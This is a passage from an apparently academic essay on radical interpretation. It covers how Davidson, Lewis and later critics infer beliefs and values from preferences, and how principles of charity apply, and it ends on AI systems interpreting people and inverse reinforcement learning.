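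The interpreter first has to find the words for "not", "and" and "or". All three can be defined from a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". "Not both S and S" is "not S", and "not both S and not-S" is a tautology, a sentence that is true whatever happens. By Jeffrey's formula, the utility of a tautology is an average of the utilities of S and not-S, so a person can't rank both S and not-S above the tautology. Davidson's interpreter looks for a way of joining two sentences that always fits this pattern of preferences and works the same in either order. He argued that only "not both" meets these conditions.

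With the connectives in hand, the interpreter can compare degrees of belief. Davidson's example uses two sentences about the next day. The first is that no nuclear war will happen, and the second is that the speaker will come across a quarter in the street. In this theory, someone might want the two to be true equally strongly, because they are already almost certain that there will be no war, and news that they expect is worth little to them. But they would mind the first being false far more than the second. If we set the utility of a tautology at 0, the formula requires that

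P(S)U(S) + P(not-S)U(not-S) = 0

Suppose that both sentences have a utility of 1, and the person gives the first a probability of 0.999 and the second a probability of 0.01. The utility of a war is then −999, and the utility of not finding a quarter is about −0.01. So if someone wants two sentences to be true equally strongly, and more than a tautology, but would mind the first being false more than the second, the interpreter can infer that they think the first is more probable.

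Utility in this sense isn't quite what people ordinarily mean by a value. A resident who was certain that the footbridge would stand would give its standing a utility of 0, however much they loved it, because they would learn nothing from being told it would stand. Davidson accepted this consequence. The resident's attachment would show in how much they minded the thought of losing the bridge.

The interpreter can now work out the rest of the language. They identify words such as "all" and "some" from the person's patterns of inference, and use these to find the grammatical roles of other words. Suppose the person gives a sentence a high probability when, and only when, it is raining nearby. The interpreter guesses that it means "it is raining". The guess gains support if the probability is close to 1 in a downpour and lower when the rain is hard to see. It also gains support if the probability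 rises when the person accepts another sentence that seems to mean "there is a patter on the roof". The interpreter gradually works out more abstract words from evidential links of this kind. Once the interpreter understands the sentences, they can tell what the person believes and desires, since they already know which sentences the person believes and which the person wants to be true.

Davidson did not think anyone learns a language this way. He wanted to show that the evidence could be enough in principle, provided that the person is largely rational and the interpreter may assume that the two of them agree on a good deal. Rabinowicz considers it "strongly questionable" whether even this could work.

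### Lewis and the physical facts about Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the interpreter far more evidence than Davidson did. Lewis's interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean. The facts include the movements of every particle in Karl's body, his physical history, and how all this would have gone in other circumstances. Davidson's interpreter has only a person's preferences between sentences, as shown in behaviour, and the surrounding circumstances. A full predictor falls between the two. It has Karl's verdicts and choices in every situation, but it need not represent anything that goes on inside him.

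Lewis asked how the physical facts determine the facts about Karl's mind. He used the all-knowing investigator only to dramatise that question, not to propose a method of investigation. He assumed that if anything determines a fact about Karl's beliefs, desires or meanings, the physical facts do. So if two accounts of Karl's values fit all the physical facts and satisfy every legitimate constraint equally well, the investigator has nothing further to discover, and Karl's values are to that extent indeterminate.

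Lewis's six constraints come from common-sense knowledge about people. One is a principle of charity, which concerns what Karl ought to believe and desire. In the examples, the footbridge resident stands in for Karl.

| Principle | What it requires | An interpretation that would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | The person's beliefs and desires give them good reasons for what they do | The resident wants the bridge closed and votes against closing it, for no reason |
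| Truthfulness | People try to use a sentence only when it is true, and expect others to do the same | "It's raining" means that a lion is present, though the resident says it only in the rain |
| Generativity | A finite set of rules, preferably simple ones, gives the meanings of all the person's sentences | "Bridge" means a bridge on weekdays and a tunnel on Sundays |
| Manifestation | People are normally disposed to say what they believe, unless they have a reason to hide it | The resident firmly believes that the bridge is unsafe, would never say so, and has nothing to hide |
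| Triangle | The person has the same beliefs and desires whether we state them in their language or in ours | The resident accepts a sentence that means "the bridge is safe" but does not believe that the bridge is safe |

Lewis preferred to begin with Karl's beliefs and desires. The investigator would work these out from the evidence that had reached Karl's senses and from all his behaviour, treating speech as just another kind of behaviour, and only then assign meanings to his sentences. In his earlier work, Davidson tried to infer a person's beliefs and meanings from the sentences they accept. Lewis thought this paid too little attention to what people do when they aren't talking. Davidson's later use of preferences partly answers this criticism, but these are still preferences between sentences.

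Nine years later, Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, decided that he had been wrong to consider Karl alone. He compared Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. When these calculators work properly, a certain state of the hardware stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. A defective one can be in the same state without the state having its normal effects. We would still say that it has the number in the register, because of what the state does in working ones. Similarly, Karl might want fame, although nothing he does suggests it, because he is in the state that normally makes people seek fame. If Lewis is right, a prediction of everything that Karl would say and do could leave out one of his desires. To find it, an investigator would have to look inside Karl and compare him with other people.

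### One set of preferences, several sets of values

Davidson and Lewis both drew on Jeffrey's theory. *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker, 1967) discusses its mathematical foundations. If a person's preferences meet certain conditions, which Broome lists, some pair of probabilities and utilities represents them. The preferences must form a complete and consistent ranking without sudden jumps. If A and B can't both be true, "A or B" must rank between them, or level with them if they are level with each other. The last condition concerns a test for equal probability. The test starts with two incompatible propositions that the person likes equally, and joins each by "or" to a third that they like more or less. If the person likes the two combinations equally, the original two propositions are equally probable. The test must give the same answer whichever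 third proposition the interpreter uses.

Even a person who meets all these conditions perfectly usually has more than one pair of probabilities and utilities that fits their preferences. If P and U fit, then so do

P'(A) = P(A)(cU(A) + d)

U'(A) = (aU(A) + b) / (cU(A) + d)

for any numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that meet three conditions. First, *ad* − *bc* must be positive. Second, *cU*(A) + *d* must be positive for every proposition A that the person ranks. Third, *cU* + *d* must equal 1 for a tautology, so that its probability is still 1.

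A little algebra shows why no preference changes. The difference between two of the new utilities is

U'(A) − U'(B) = (*ad* − *bc*)(U(A) − U(B)) / [(*cU*(A) + *d*)(*cU*(B) + *d*)]

Everything on the right except U(A) − U(B) is positive, so A ranks above B on the new utilities exactly when it did on the old ones. The new probabilities also add up properly and satisfy Jeffrey's averaging formula.

Let S be "the old footbridge is still there next spring". Suppose the resident gives S a probability of 0.5, a utility of 1 to S and a utility of −1 to not-S. A tautology then has a utility of 0. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 1, the probability of S becomes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The utility of S becomes 1 / 1.5 = 2/3, and the utility of not-S becomes −1 / 0.5 = −2. If *c* is −0.5 instead, the probability of S falls to 0.25, and the utilities of S and not-S become 2 and −2/3.

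| Reading of the resident | P(S) | U(S) | P(not-S) | U(not-S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (*c* = 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Optimistic (*c* = 0.5) | 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.25 | −2 |
| Pessimistic (*c* = −0.5) | 0.25 | 2 | 0.75 | −2/3 |

In each row, probability times utility is 0.5 for S and −0.5 for not-S. The preferences determine these products but not the probabilities and utilities themselves. All three readings are possible as long as everything the resident considers has an original utility strictly between −2 and 2.

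The utilities in the table differ partly because good news is worth less to someone who expects it. But the readings also differ in what they imply the resident cares about. Suppose the bridge could be gone next spring either because the council replaced it (probability 1/6, utility 0) or because it collapsed (probability 1/3, utility −1.5). The average for not-S is still −1. On the original reading, a collapse is 1.5 times as far below replacement as keeping the bridge is above it. On the optimistic reading, the utility of a collapse falls to −6, and it is nine times as far below. On the pessimistic reading, it is less than half as far below. The same preferences can therefore belong to someone who dreads a collapse or to someone who mainly wants to keep the bridge.

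The resident's preferences after hearing news don't show which reading is right either. In Jeffrey's theory, a rational person who has learned that E is true ranks any proposition A by the original utility of "A and E", and the three readings agree on that order. A system could therefore predict which of any two things the resident would prefer after any engineer's report and still have no basis for choosing among the readings. An earlier rival reading, which halved every probability, was easy to dismiss because it implied that someone who watches the bridge fall only half believes that it fell. These three can't be dismissed that way, because on each of them the resident is certain of what they have learned.

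The optimistic reading is also strange because it makes the resident's beliefs about a fair coin depend on what is at stake. Suppose the resident learns that the bridge will stay up if the coin lands heads and collapse if it lands tails. On the original reading, they think heads and tails equally likely. On the optimistic reading, their probability for heads is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.25), or about 86 percent. If tails would save the bridge instead, they would be about 86 percent confident of tails. On the pessimistic reading, they give the worse result a probability of 78 percent. An interpreter can exclude both readings by assuming that the resident's beliefs about coins don't depend on the stakes. Ramsey's method includes an assumption of this kind, but Jeffrey's conditions don't.

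If utility has no limit in either direction, preferences fix the probabilities. A positive *c* would make *cU* + *d* negative for a sufficiently bad possibility, and a negative *c* would do the same for a sufficiently good one, so *c* has to be 0. The utilities can then change only in their zero point and unit, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A limited range of utilities also reduces the ambiguity if it is wide. If the resident's utilities ran from −10 to 10, *c* would have to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and the probability of S between 0.45 and 0.55. So the ambiguity may be small for someone who can imagine far better and far worse things than the fate of a footbridge, but we can't tell this from preferences about the footbridge alone.

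Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people have unlimited utilities, and they deny that anyone needs them in order to have beliefs and desires. They also mention the St Petersburg paradox, in which a game gives 2 units of utility if a coin's first heads comes on the first toss, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, and a person who maximised expected utility would give up any finite prize to play. Some philosophers conclude that unlimited utilities are irrational.

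A similar ambiguity affects theories that do use gambles, if a prize's value depends on the circumstances when the person receives it. Economists call this state-dependent utility. Suppose the resident is indifferent between winning £10 if the bridge collapses and winning £10 if it doesn't. They may think the two outcomes equally likely and value the money equally in both. Or they may think a collapse only 25 percent likely but value money three times as much after one, because they expect bills. Probability times value is then still the same for both bets (0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1), so the resident's indifference fits either description.

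### The trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson use the gap between preferences and beliefs to object to the view that the physical facts, together with principles of interpretation, determine what a person believes, desires and means. They argue that defenders of this view have to rely on decision theory to get started, and that every existing decision theory has at least one of three faults: it leaves the right interpretation open, it demands more than ordinary people can satisfy, or it needs information that the interpreter could not have.

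Jeffrey's theory leaves the interpretation open. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson give the example of Karla, who considers two propositions: that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career. They argue that her preferences can't show which she thinks more likely. This is true only if she finds one proposition more welcome than the other. If she doesn't care where it snows, the two are probably equally welcome, so the transformation multiplies both probabilities by the same number, and their order is the same on every reading. But the general point is correct, as S and not-S show in the footbridge case.

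They also show that the ambiguity would extend to meanings. Davidson's interpreter looks for translations that make most of the sentences a person accepts come out true. If accepting a sentence means giving it a probability above one half, the resident accepts S on the optimistic reading and rejects it on the pessimistic one. The interpreter would then fit translations to two different sets of accepted sentences, and could end up with two different languages.

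The statistician Leonard Savage's decision theory does give a unique set of probabilities, but it assumes too much. Savage assumed that, for every possible outcome, people have preferences about an act that would produce that outcome whatever happened. A more recent version needs only two such acts. But if Karla thinks a meteorite might wipe out humanity, each act would have to have the same result for her whether the meteorite struck or humanity survived for another 200,000 years. She is unlikely to have a preference about an act she considers impossible, and no experimenter could offer it to her.

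Other proposals need information that choices can't provide. The philosopher James Joyce added facts about which of two propositions a person believes more strongly. This solves the mathematical problem, but those facts are part of what the interpreter is trying to discover. Richard Bradley added preferences about conditional sentences, such as "if it's chicken for dinner, there will be white wine". An experimenter can offer someone a choice between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no choice would show whether the person would rather learn that there will be white wine if it's chicken or that there will be beer if it's beef.

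This would matter less if Karla's beliefs and desires were indeterminate wherever her preferences left them open. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that they often aren't. On their view, there can be a fact about which of two things she thinks more likely even when we can't infer it from her preferences. This assumption is plausible for everyday beliefs about snow. Someone who rejects it could accept the mathematics and conclude that the three readings of the resident are equally good.

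### Replies to the trilemma

Davidson was open to this conclusion. According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, he sometimes compared acceptable interpretations of a person to different scales for measuring temperature. The comparison works for utilities that differ only in their zero point and unit, because every statement about temperature on one scale has an equivalent on another. It could also work for the three readings of the resident, since a formula connects them. But then the question "Does the resident dread a collapse?" would have no answer until someone chose a scale.

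Lewis accepted some indeterminacy too. He thought that the meanings of whole sentences do not settle the meanings of their parts, and that there might be no interpretation of a person that fits all the constraints perfectly. Different compromises would then be equally good. His example was the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two conflicting accounts of someone's beliefs and desires could both fit perfectly. If anyone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he wrote, that would show that "we have not yet found all the constraints."

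The three readings of the resident are a good test of this. All three satisfy Jeffrey's conditions, so Lewis would have said that some constraint is missing. That may well be right, and an obvious candidate is the assumption that beliefs about a coin don't depend on the stakes. But he called his view a credo and gave no argument that the missing constraints always exist.

In 1983 Lewis also considered what to say about a person when several interpretations tie for best. We could attribute only the attitudes on which they agree or, more daringly, every attitude that any of them assigns. Under the cautious policy, the town would learn that the resident wants the bridge to stay, but not how likely the resident thinks a collapse is. Under the daring policy, the resident would count as both optimistic and pessimistic about the risk of collapse. The cautious policy is safer for a machine that has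 to act on someone's values, although it may leave out what the machine most needs to know.

Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, replies that the trilemma does not apply to Lewis's theory, because Lewis never thought that preferences alone determine beliefs and desires. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson present the theory as if the investigator read Karl's preferences from his behaviour and then used a theorem to derive everything else from them. In Elliott's account, the basic facts are instead about the inner states that typically cause human behaviour and how those states change with evidence. Karl may count as fearing clowns because he would run if he saw one, even if he never sees one.

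Elliott also distinguishes what a decision theory requires from what a theorem about it requires. Rabinowicz objected that Bolker's theorem needs more propositions than any language has sentences, which is a serious problem for Davidson's version. But a person can behave exactly as Jeffrey's theory predicts without meeting every condition of the theorem. Lewis required even less, since he thought that, according to common sense, people are only roughly rational. On this reading, his view largely avoids the objection that decision theory demands too much of ordinary people.

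Inferring people's preferences from their choices is also complicated because the options they have can change their beliefs. In one of Elliott's examples, Karl is cycling towards another cyclist who is in the wrong lane. He would most like to change lanes, then to continue and let the other cyclist go around him, and least of all to stop. But if he discovered that he couldn't change lanes, he might suspect that the other cyclist couldn't either, and stop instead of continuing. The same thing can happen when researchers ask people to compare two options at a time, as the developers of reward models do, because people may draw conclusions from the absence of a third option.

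This approach may also be circular. To judge whether Karl chose well, the investigator has to know what he thought his options were, which is already a fact about his beliefs. Elliott answers that the investigator can work out Karl's options, experiences, beliefs and desires all at once. The philosopher Robert Williams has described a fatalist who is always certain that the action they take is the only one possible. Any behaviour would be rational for such a person, so behaviour alone can't rule out that Karl is one. But someone with ordinary experience and reasonable starting beliefs would not become such a fatalist, so the investigator has grounds to reject this interpretation.

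Elliott makes a good case that Hattiangadi and Stefánsson misread Lewis, but the ambiguity remains. On the simplified model that Elliott takes from Lewis, an interpretation fits if it makes sense of what Karl would do after any possible sequence of evidence. But the three readings of the resident still imply the same choices, because they rank every option in the same order after any news. Elliott quotes Lewis's own admission that principles of fit can be expected to "underdetermine the assignment of content very badly". Hattiangadi and Stefánsson mention a more extreme example from Williams, in which a person who gives very low probability to events outside their immediate surroundings, and is indifferent to them, might behave just like someone who cares about distant people.

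To exclude these interpretations, Lewis needed what Elliott calls principles of humanity, which are presumptions about what people can reasonably believe and want. They count against attributing to someone a basic desire for a saucer of mud, and presumably also against attributing the belief that a coin is more likely to land on whichever side would save the bridge. These presumptions don't follow from the person's preferences, so the interpreter has to supply them.

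## The principle of charity and the values it assumes

Philosophers usually group the assumptions an interpreter has to supply under the name "principle of charity". They have stated the principle in several ways, and an interpreter who switches versions may attribute different values to the same person.

### Why consistency is not enough

A cautious interpreter might assume only that people are consistent, meaning that their beliefs obey the laws of probability, that they take account of new evidence, and that they choose whatever they expect to turn out best. Williams calls this structural rationality in *Normative Reference Magnets*. A person could be structurally rational and still want a saucer of mud for its own sake, not care what happens to them on future Tuesdays, or conclude from an ordinary morning that the world will explode tomorrow.

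Someone who really had these attitudes would probably act on them, and an interpreter would notice. Absurd readings that fit a sensible person's behaviour perfectly are harder to deal with. Lewis sketched an argument for such readings in the 1980s, and Williams (2016) worked it out in detail in *Representational Scepticism*. Karl sees a box of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw and hits the near end, so that the notes fly up and he can catch them. The obvious explanation is that he wants to be rich and believes he lives in a world like ours. But he would also hit the seesaw if he believed things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and wanted to be rich in a world like that. This region, which contains everything he can perceive or directly affect, is his "bubble".

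An example with invented numbers shows why Karl's other choices would not help. Suppose someone can send money to flood victims abroad, and would get the same receipt and see the same news reports even if nothing existed outside their bubble. Sending the money has the same average value under three readings.

| Reading of the donor | Probability that the victims exist | Value of giving if they exist | Value of giving if they don't | Average |
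|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 10 | 0 | 9.9 |
| Swapped | 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Levelled | 0.5 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

On the ordinary reading, the donor cares about the victims. On the swapped reading, they are almost sure there are no victims and like sending money anyway. On the levelled reading, they have no opinion about whether the victims exist and don't mind either way. If keeping the money has an average value of 3.96 on the ordinary reading, the same method can assign it that value on the other two, so the donor gives on all three.

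News from abroad doesn't help either, because any report the donor could receive is equally likely whether or not the victims exist, so it doesn't change the odds. Williams proves that readings related in this way agree on every choice after any evidence, given a decision theory like Jeffrey's and a finite number of possibilities. The argument as Lewis sketched it fails on the rival decision theory he held, but Williams sets out ways to generalise it.

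A full predictor could therefore forecast every donation this person would make and still have no basis for saying whether they care about anyone far away. Asking the donor would not help, because what they mean by "victims" depends on the beliefs in dispute. Williams finds it astonishingly radical to conclude that there is no fact about which reading is right, because this implies that there is no fact about whether anyone ever thinks about distant stars. The alternative is to look for a further constraint on interpretation.

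### Versions of the principle

The simplest constraint is to maximize agreement. Davidson once described the interpreter's aim as a theory on which the other person is consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by the interpreter's own standards. If the interpreter believes that distant people exist and cares about them, this constraint selects the ordinary reading of the donor, because that reading produces the most agreement.

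Lewis thought that simply maximising agreement was crude. People have had different lives, and an interpreter shouldn't attribute a belief to Karl if nothing in Karl's life gave him a reason to hold it. The interpreter should even attribute errors to Karl if they would have made the same errors with his evidence and training. Lewis's improved version requires a single method of learning from evidence, M, and a single set of basic values, V, that work for both people:

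M(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs, and M(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs

V(our beliefs) ≈ our desires, and V(Karl's beliefs) ≈ Karl's desires

The method and the values are the same in each pair, so any difference between Karl's desires and ours should come from different beliefs, which should in turn come from different evidence. The match is only approximate because training can also change people's methods and basic values. For example, Karl may have learned to distrust hasty generalisations, or to like raw eel. Lewis admitted that common sense doesn't tell us exactly what training does, so he didn't want interpreters to apply the principle too strictly.

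The philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a "principle of humanity" in 1973. An interpreter following it assumes that a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings are connected in ways as similar as possible to the interpreter's own. The beliefs and desires themselves may be very different, as long as the interpreter can see how someone in that position would come to have them.

All these versions take the interpreter as the standard, whereas Williams's takes what people really have reason to believe and do. In his version, the correct interpretation makes a person consistent and as responsive as possible to good reasons, which Williams calls substantive rationality. Suppose someone has seen 500 emeralds, all green. They might conclude that all emeralds are green, or that all are "grue", which means green if first observed before a certain date and blue if first observed later. Both conclusions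 fit the evidence and can be consistent with the person's other beliefs. If only the first is a good conclusion, we should take the person to believe it, other things being equal. Williams accepts that this premise is open to dispute, since some probability theorists deny that either conclusion is more reasonable.

Siantonas (2023), in a doctoral thesis that develops Williams's work, proposes a different standard, on which the correct interpretation is the one that represents the person as best disposed to know things.

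### One repugnant verdict

The versions lead to different interpretations when an interpreter finds someone's verdict repugnant. Suppose a shopkeeper catches a hungry boy stealing bread and lets him go. An old man says this was wrong and the shopkeeper should have beaten the boy. The old man grew up during a famine, when thefts from the village store led to deaths, and adults beat him whenever he stole. The table pairs each version with a reading of his verdict that it might support. The last two columns show what he would say about the shopkeeper, on that reading, if someone changed his mind about the facts.

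| Version | What the old man values | Why he condemns the shopkeeper | If convinced that a beating would do the boy no good | If convinced that food will never run short again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum agreement | The boy's welfare | He thinks a beating now will keep the boy out of prison | "That was right" | "That was wrong" |
| Lewis's improved version | Everyone having enough to eat | His childhood taught him that unpunished theft leads to hunger | "That was wrong" | "That was right" |
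| Principle of humanity | The punishment of thieves, for its own sake | Anyone with his upbringing might come to want this | "That was wrong" | "That was wrong" |
| Substantive rationality | Blaming people for what is really wrong | He has a false belief about what is wrong | "That was wrong" | "That was wrong" |

The principles favour different readings, though none requires the interpreter to accept the reading paired with it, and a fuller description of the old man's life might change which reading each one favours. An interpreter who wants as much agreement as possible will look for a mistake about the facts, because then the old man can share the interpreter's concern for the boy. Lewis would ask where the mistake came from. Nothing in the old man's life suggests that beatings keep boys out of prison, but a good deal in it suggests that theft causes hunger.

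Williams's version assumes that we use the concept of moral wrongness to decide whom to blame. If we judge that someone acted wrongly and had no excuse, we blame them, and if we judge that they did not act wrongly, we don't. Wrongness is a good reason for blame, whereas a failure to maximise pleasure, for example, may not be. So if a person uses some concept to decide whom to blame, we make the best sense of them by taking that concept to be moral wrongness, even if they apply it to the wrong acts. Two societies with opposed moral codes can then disagree about a single subject instead of talking about different ones. Williams considers a case much like the old man's, in which Sarpek, a Klingon with a depraved code of honour, blames people for acts of mercy. Williams makes no exception for Sarpek and assumes that his repugnant views really are about morality, though critics might doubt that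 he is responding to reasons at all when he blames someone for her kindness.

All four readings predict the verdict the old man gave. As with the footbridge, forecasts of what he would say after learning more could exclude some of them. But if he would condemn the shopkeeper whatever he learned about beatings or the food supply, an interpreter could still say either that he values punishment for its own sake or that he wants to blame only real wrongdoing and is mistaken about what counts as wrongdoing. Even a forecast that an hour's talk about mercy would change his verdict would not decide between these, because the talk might correct a false moral belief or give him a new value.

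### Must interpreter and subject share values?

Davidson thought that an interpreter has no choice about charity. On his view, a person can have a belief about disease only if they also have many true beliefs about disease, because otherwise nothing would make the belief about disease. He applied similar reasoning to desires. To find out what someone wants, the interpreter has to identify things that affect both of them and assume that these cause broadly similar desires in each. He concluded that creatures who can understand each other "necessarily share their leading values". They must agree about enough for their disagreements to make sense. Two people can't disagree about whether the footbridge is worth keeping unless they have in mind the same bridge and the same aspects of it.

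He also expected, more boldly, that people's "enlightened" values would converge on basic matters if people fully understood each other. Enlightened values are the ones people would have if they were right about all the non-evaluative facts. On his view, if neither ignorance nor confusion explains an apparent difference in values between two people, the difference is not genuine and someone has misinterpreted someone else.

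Robert Myers defends the extension from beliefs to values in *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument* (2016), written with Claudine Verheggen. Myers argues that, for Davidson, the conditions that make most of our beliefs true also make our desires and values objective. He rejects the common reading of Davidson as a follower of Hume, who based motivation on desire and left no room for objective reasons to act. The argument requires that a desire can be correct or incorrect, much as a belief can. This is somewhat plausible, since people do criticise their own desires. For example, someone who finds that they wanted a job only because they misunderstood it will usually say that they were wrong to want it.

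Engel (2017), in *Davidson on the Objectivity of Values and Reasons*, finds the argument weaker for desires than for beliefs. Desires don't support each other as closely as beliefs do, so an interpreter has less of a pattern to work with. If someone believes that a cloud is passing over the sun, we can infer that they believe opaque objects can hide a source of light, whereas wanting an ice cream doesn't imply wanting a strawberry one. Engel thinks Davidson has to rely on desires that include a belief about what is good. But such desires will converge only if people share criteria for settling disputes about value, and the criteria for a concept such as justice are themselves evaluative and disputed. It would be circular to reply that enlightened people would share them.

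In *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, Lillehammer accepts Davidson's theory of interpretation for the sake of argument and asks how much agreement it secures. It may secure only enough for people to understand each other. Communists, liberals and the Taliban could then all count as believers in justice, which would be little comfort without some prospect of resolving the conflict between their ideas of it. The stronger claim that enlightened people would converge on such matters doesn't follow, because people who have mastered the same concept and agree on the facts may still have no determinate answer. They may agree that a compliment is right only if it does the recipient good, but disagree about what counts as good. They may also face a new kind of case that their criteria don't cover, or dispute the criteria themselves.

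According to Lillehammer, convergence is most plausible for comparatively formal values, such as consistency, considering all the evidence, and doing what one judges best overall. Even a desire for a saucer of mud might be intelligible in someone whose other attitudes were coherent and mostly ordinary. Lewis had also considered a Davidsonian account of mind and value, and called it "too good to be true".

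Davidson's text supports the narrower reading, since he wrote that fairness, justice and social welfare "play no favored role" in working out what other people want. The old man prefers bread to hunger, dislikes pain and draws sensible conclusions from his experience, so an interpreter has plenty of common ground from which to understand him, even if he doesn't value mercy. Davidson's argument may show that we could not interpret a creature with no values like ours, but people who already understand each other disagree mostly about values that the argument doesn't cover.

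### What charitable interpreters may miss

Interpreters who look for agreement may find it where there is none. The old man may simply enjoy the thought of a thief getting hurt, but an interpreter who treats every difference they can't understand as a sign of misinterpretation will be reluctant to accept this. The less imagination they have, the more differences they will explain away. They may also miss a speaker's mistakes. If they assume that the old man chose his words sensibly, they may invent a value that justifies those words, when he was only tired and repeating what his father used to say.

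Davidson had a partial answer. Charity in his sense is a condition for attributing any motives to people at all, not advice to view their motives generously. Once interpreters have enough common ground with someone, they can recognise folly, confusion and disagreement. Davidson also thought disagreements about particular acts are usually easier to understand than disagreements about general principles.

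Too little charity can hide people's values as much as too much charity can. Davidson repeats a story from the travel writer Bruce Chatwin about Patagonia. Darwin had considered the people there brutes with a language of grunts, but Thomas Bridges, a missionary there in the 1880s, found that their language had a complex structure and a vocabulary nobody had suspected. Outsiders who found few words for moral ideas in such languages had often concluded that the speakers had no such ideas.

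This doesn't tell an interpreter when to stop looking for agreement. Lewis's version gives better guidance, since the interpreter has to find an explanation in the person's evidence. But it allows training to change basic values and sets no limit on how much. If an upbringing can teach someone to like raw eel, perhaps it can also teach them to like beatings. The interpreter may then attribute to them either a shared value and unusual beliefs or a different value and ordinary beliefs.

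Several charitable interpreters may therefore reach different readings without making a mistake. One might decide that by "wrong" the old man means only "against the law", and that he values obeying it. Another might decide that he means what we mean and cares about the boy, but is badly misinformed about beatings. A third might decide that he values mercy but that his reasoning is confused in this one case. Each interpreter preserves some agreement with the old man by giving up a little elsewhere. Davidson recognised such trade-offs between meaning, fact and reasoning, and accepted that there is "not necessarily just one correct theory" in these cases.

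He still held that the best interpretation an interpreter can devise is as objective as anything could be, because we have no other idea of people's real beliefs and desires to compare it with. This answers a sceptic who thinks that all interpretation distorts, but it doesn't help the town decide which of the three accounts of the old man to act on.

### Whose standards would an AI interpreter use?

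These arguments are about people who interpret other people. Any implications for an AI system that interprets people are inferences and should not be attributed to Davidson or Williams.

Davidson's interpreter uses their own standards because they have no others. Davidson applied the same idea to comparisons between people. In his example, a seller must judge which of two buyers wants a house more, and he argued that the seller's own central values already provide a basis for the comparison. He wrote, "These norms we do not choose," and concluded that having them involves no value judgment. An AI system's standards, however, depend partly on people's choices about its training data, raters and instructions. If the town asked such a system whether one resident's attachment to the footbridge was stronger than another's fear of it, the answer might reflect those choices. In that case, Davidson's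 reason for thinking that no value judgment is involved would not apply.

Training on human text probably supplies some of the standards. People write about flood victims as real and about saucers of mud as not worth wanting, so a language model is unlikely to produce the reading that a donor cares only about receipts. The training text also contains many examples of people drawing conclusions from evidence and giving reasons for what they do. Lillehammer thinks Davidson's argument can establish roughly this much common ground, and it may be enough to exclude the bubble readings in practice.

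Human writing is not enough to settle how to interpret the old man. It includes defences of beating thieves, condemnations of it, and sympathetic accounts of how a famine changes people. A model trained on all of this could plausibly produce any of the readings in the table if asked. It could even predict which reading a particular judge, priest or historian would prefer, but those predictions wouldn't give it a reason to adopt one of the readings itself. More text would improve the predictions without supplying that reason.

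When nobody specifies a standard, the model will still apply one, based on the views common in its training text and the answers its developer rewarded. In Johnson and colleagues' example, GPT-3 recast Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, which seems to interpret one society by another's standards. In Wu and Dreher's study, models attributed flattering motives to the whistleblowing physician. They may have applied too much charity, although the study did not test this explanation.

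Davidson might have denied that such a system has standards of its own. In his 1990 essay "Turing's Test", he argued that a computer's typed answers can't show that it means anything by them, because meaning requires a history of dealing with other people and with objects in a shared world. On this view, a system trained only on text would be applying the standards of the people who wrote or selected the text. The objection has less force against systems that also use cameras, tools or robot bodies.

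In Williams's version, the correct interpretation depends on what the good reasons are, not on who is interpreting. But a system can apply only a particular theory of good reasons, and people disagree about those theories, so it still matters whose standards the system uses. Williams (2021) says in *The Metaphysics of Representation* that our usual theories of rationality often presuppose a human psychology, and that interpreting an alien mind would require an account of alien rationality that we don't have. An AI system that interprets humans is better placed, because human writing contains a great deal about how humans think. But the writing on whether theft is a good reason to beat a hungry child consists mostly of disagreement.

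A developer might have the system interpret each person by their own standards, to avoid imposing anyone else's. But finding out what the old man's standards are already requires interpreting him. The system could start from ordinary human assumptions and revise them as it learned more about him, though those initial assumptions might still affect its conclusions. It could at least state the assumptions behind its answer, telling the town that the old man cares about hunger if his basic values are like the interpreter's, and about punishment if his upbringing changed them.

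## Separating a person's values from their mistakes

When someone acts strangely, an interpreter can conclude that they have an unusual value or that they made a mistake. Principles of charity discourage both explanations, but people do make mistakes, and a machine that learns values from behaviour has to recognise them. Machine-learning researchers have formalised this problem, which makes it possible to prove how far a person's behaviour can distinguish their values from their mistakes.

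### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each act in each situation, and a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare it with very similar methods that economists developed separately. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

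A person's policy is the rule for what they do in each situation, so a full predictor in effect has the person's policy. To infer a reward function from a policy, an algorithm also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour. The simplest model assumes that people always choose the best option. A more common one, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of each act proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the total reward the person can expect after the act and β measures how reliably they choose better options over worse ones. For two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with expected total rewards in place of scores.

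This model assumes that mistakes are random and that worse mistakes are rarer, but real mistakes are often systematic. Suppose someone values their health, so that salad is one point better for them than cake, but they eat cake every evening. The formula gives cake a probability of 27 percent on a given evening, and ten cakes in a row a probability of about two in a million. An algorithm that uses the formula will therefore infer that the person prefers cake.

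### Ambiguities that more observation can reduce

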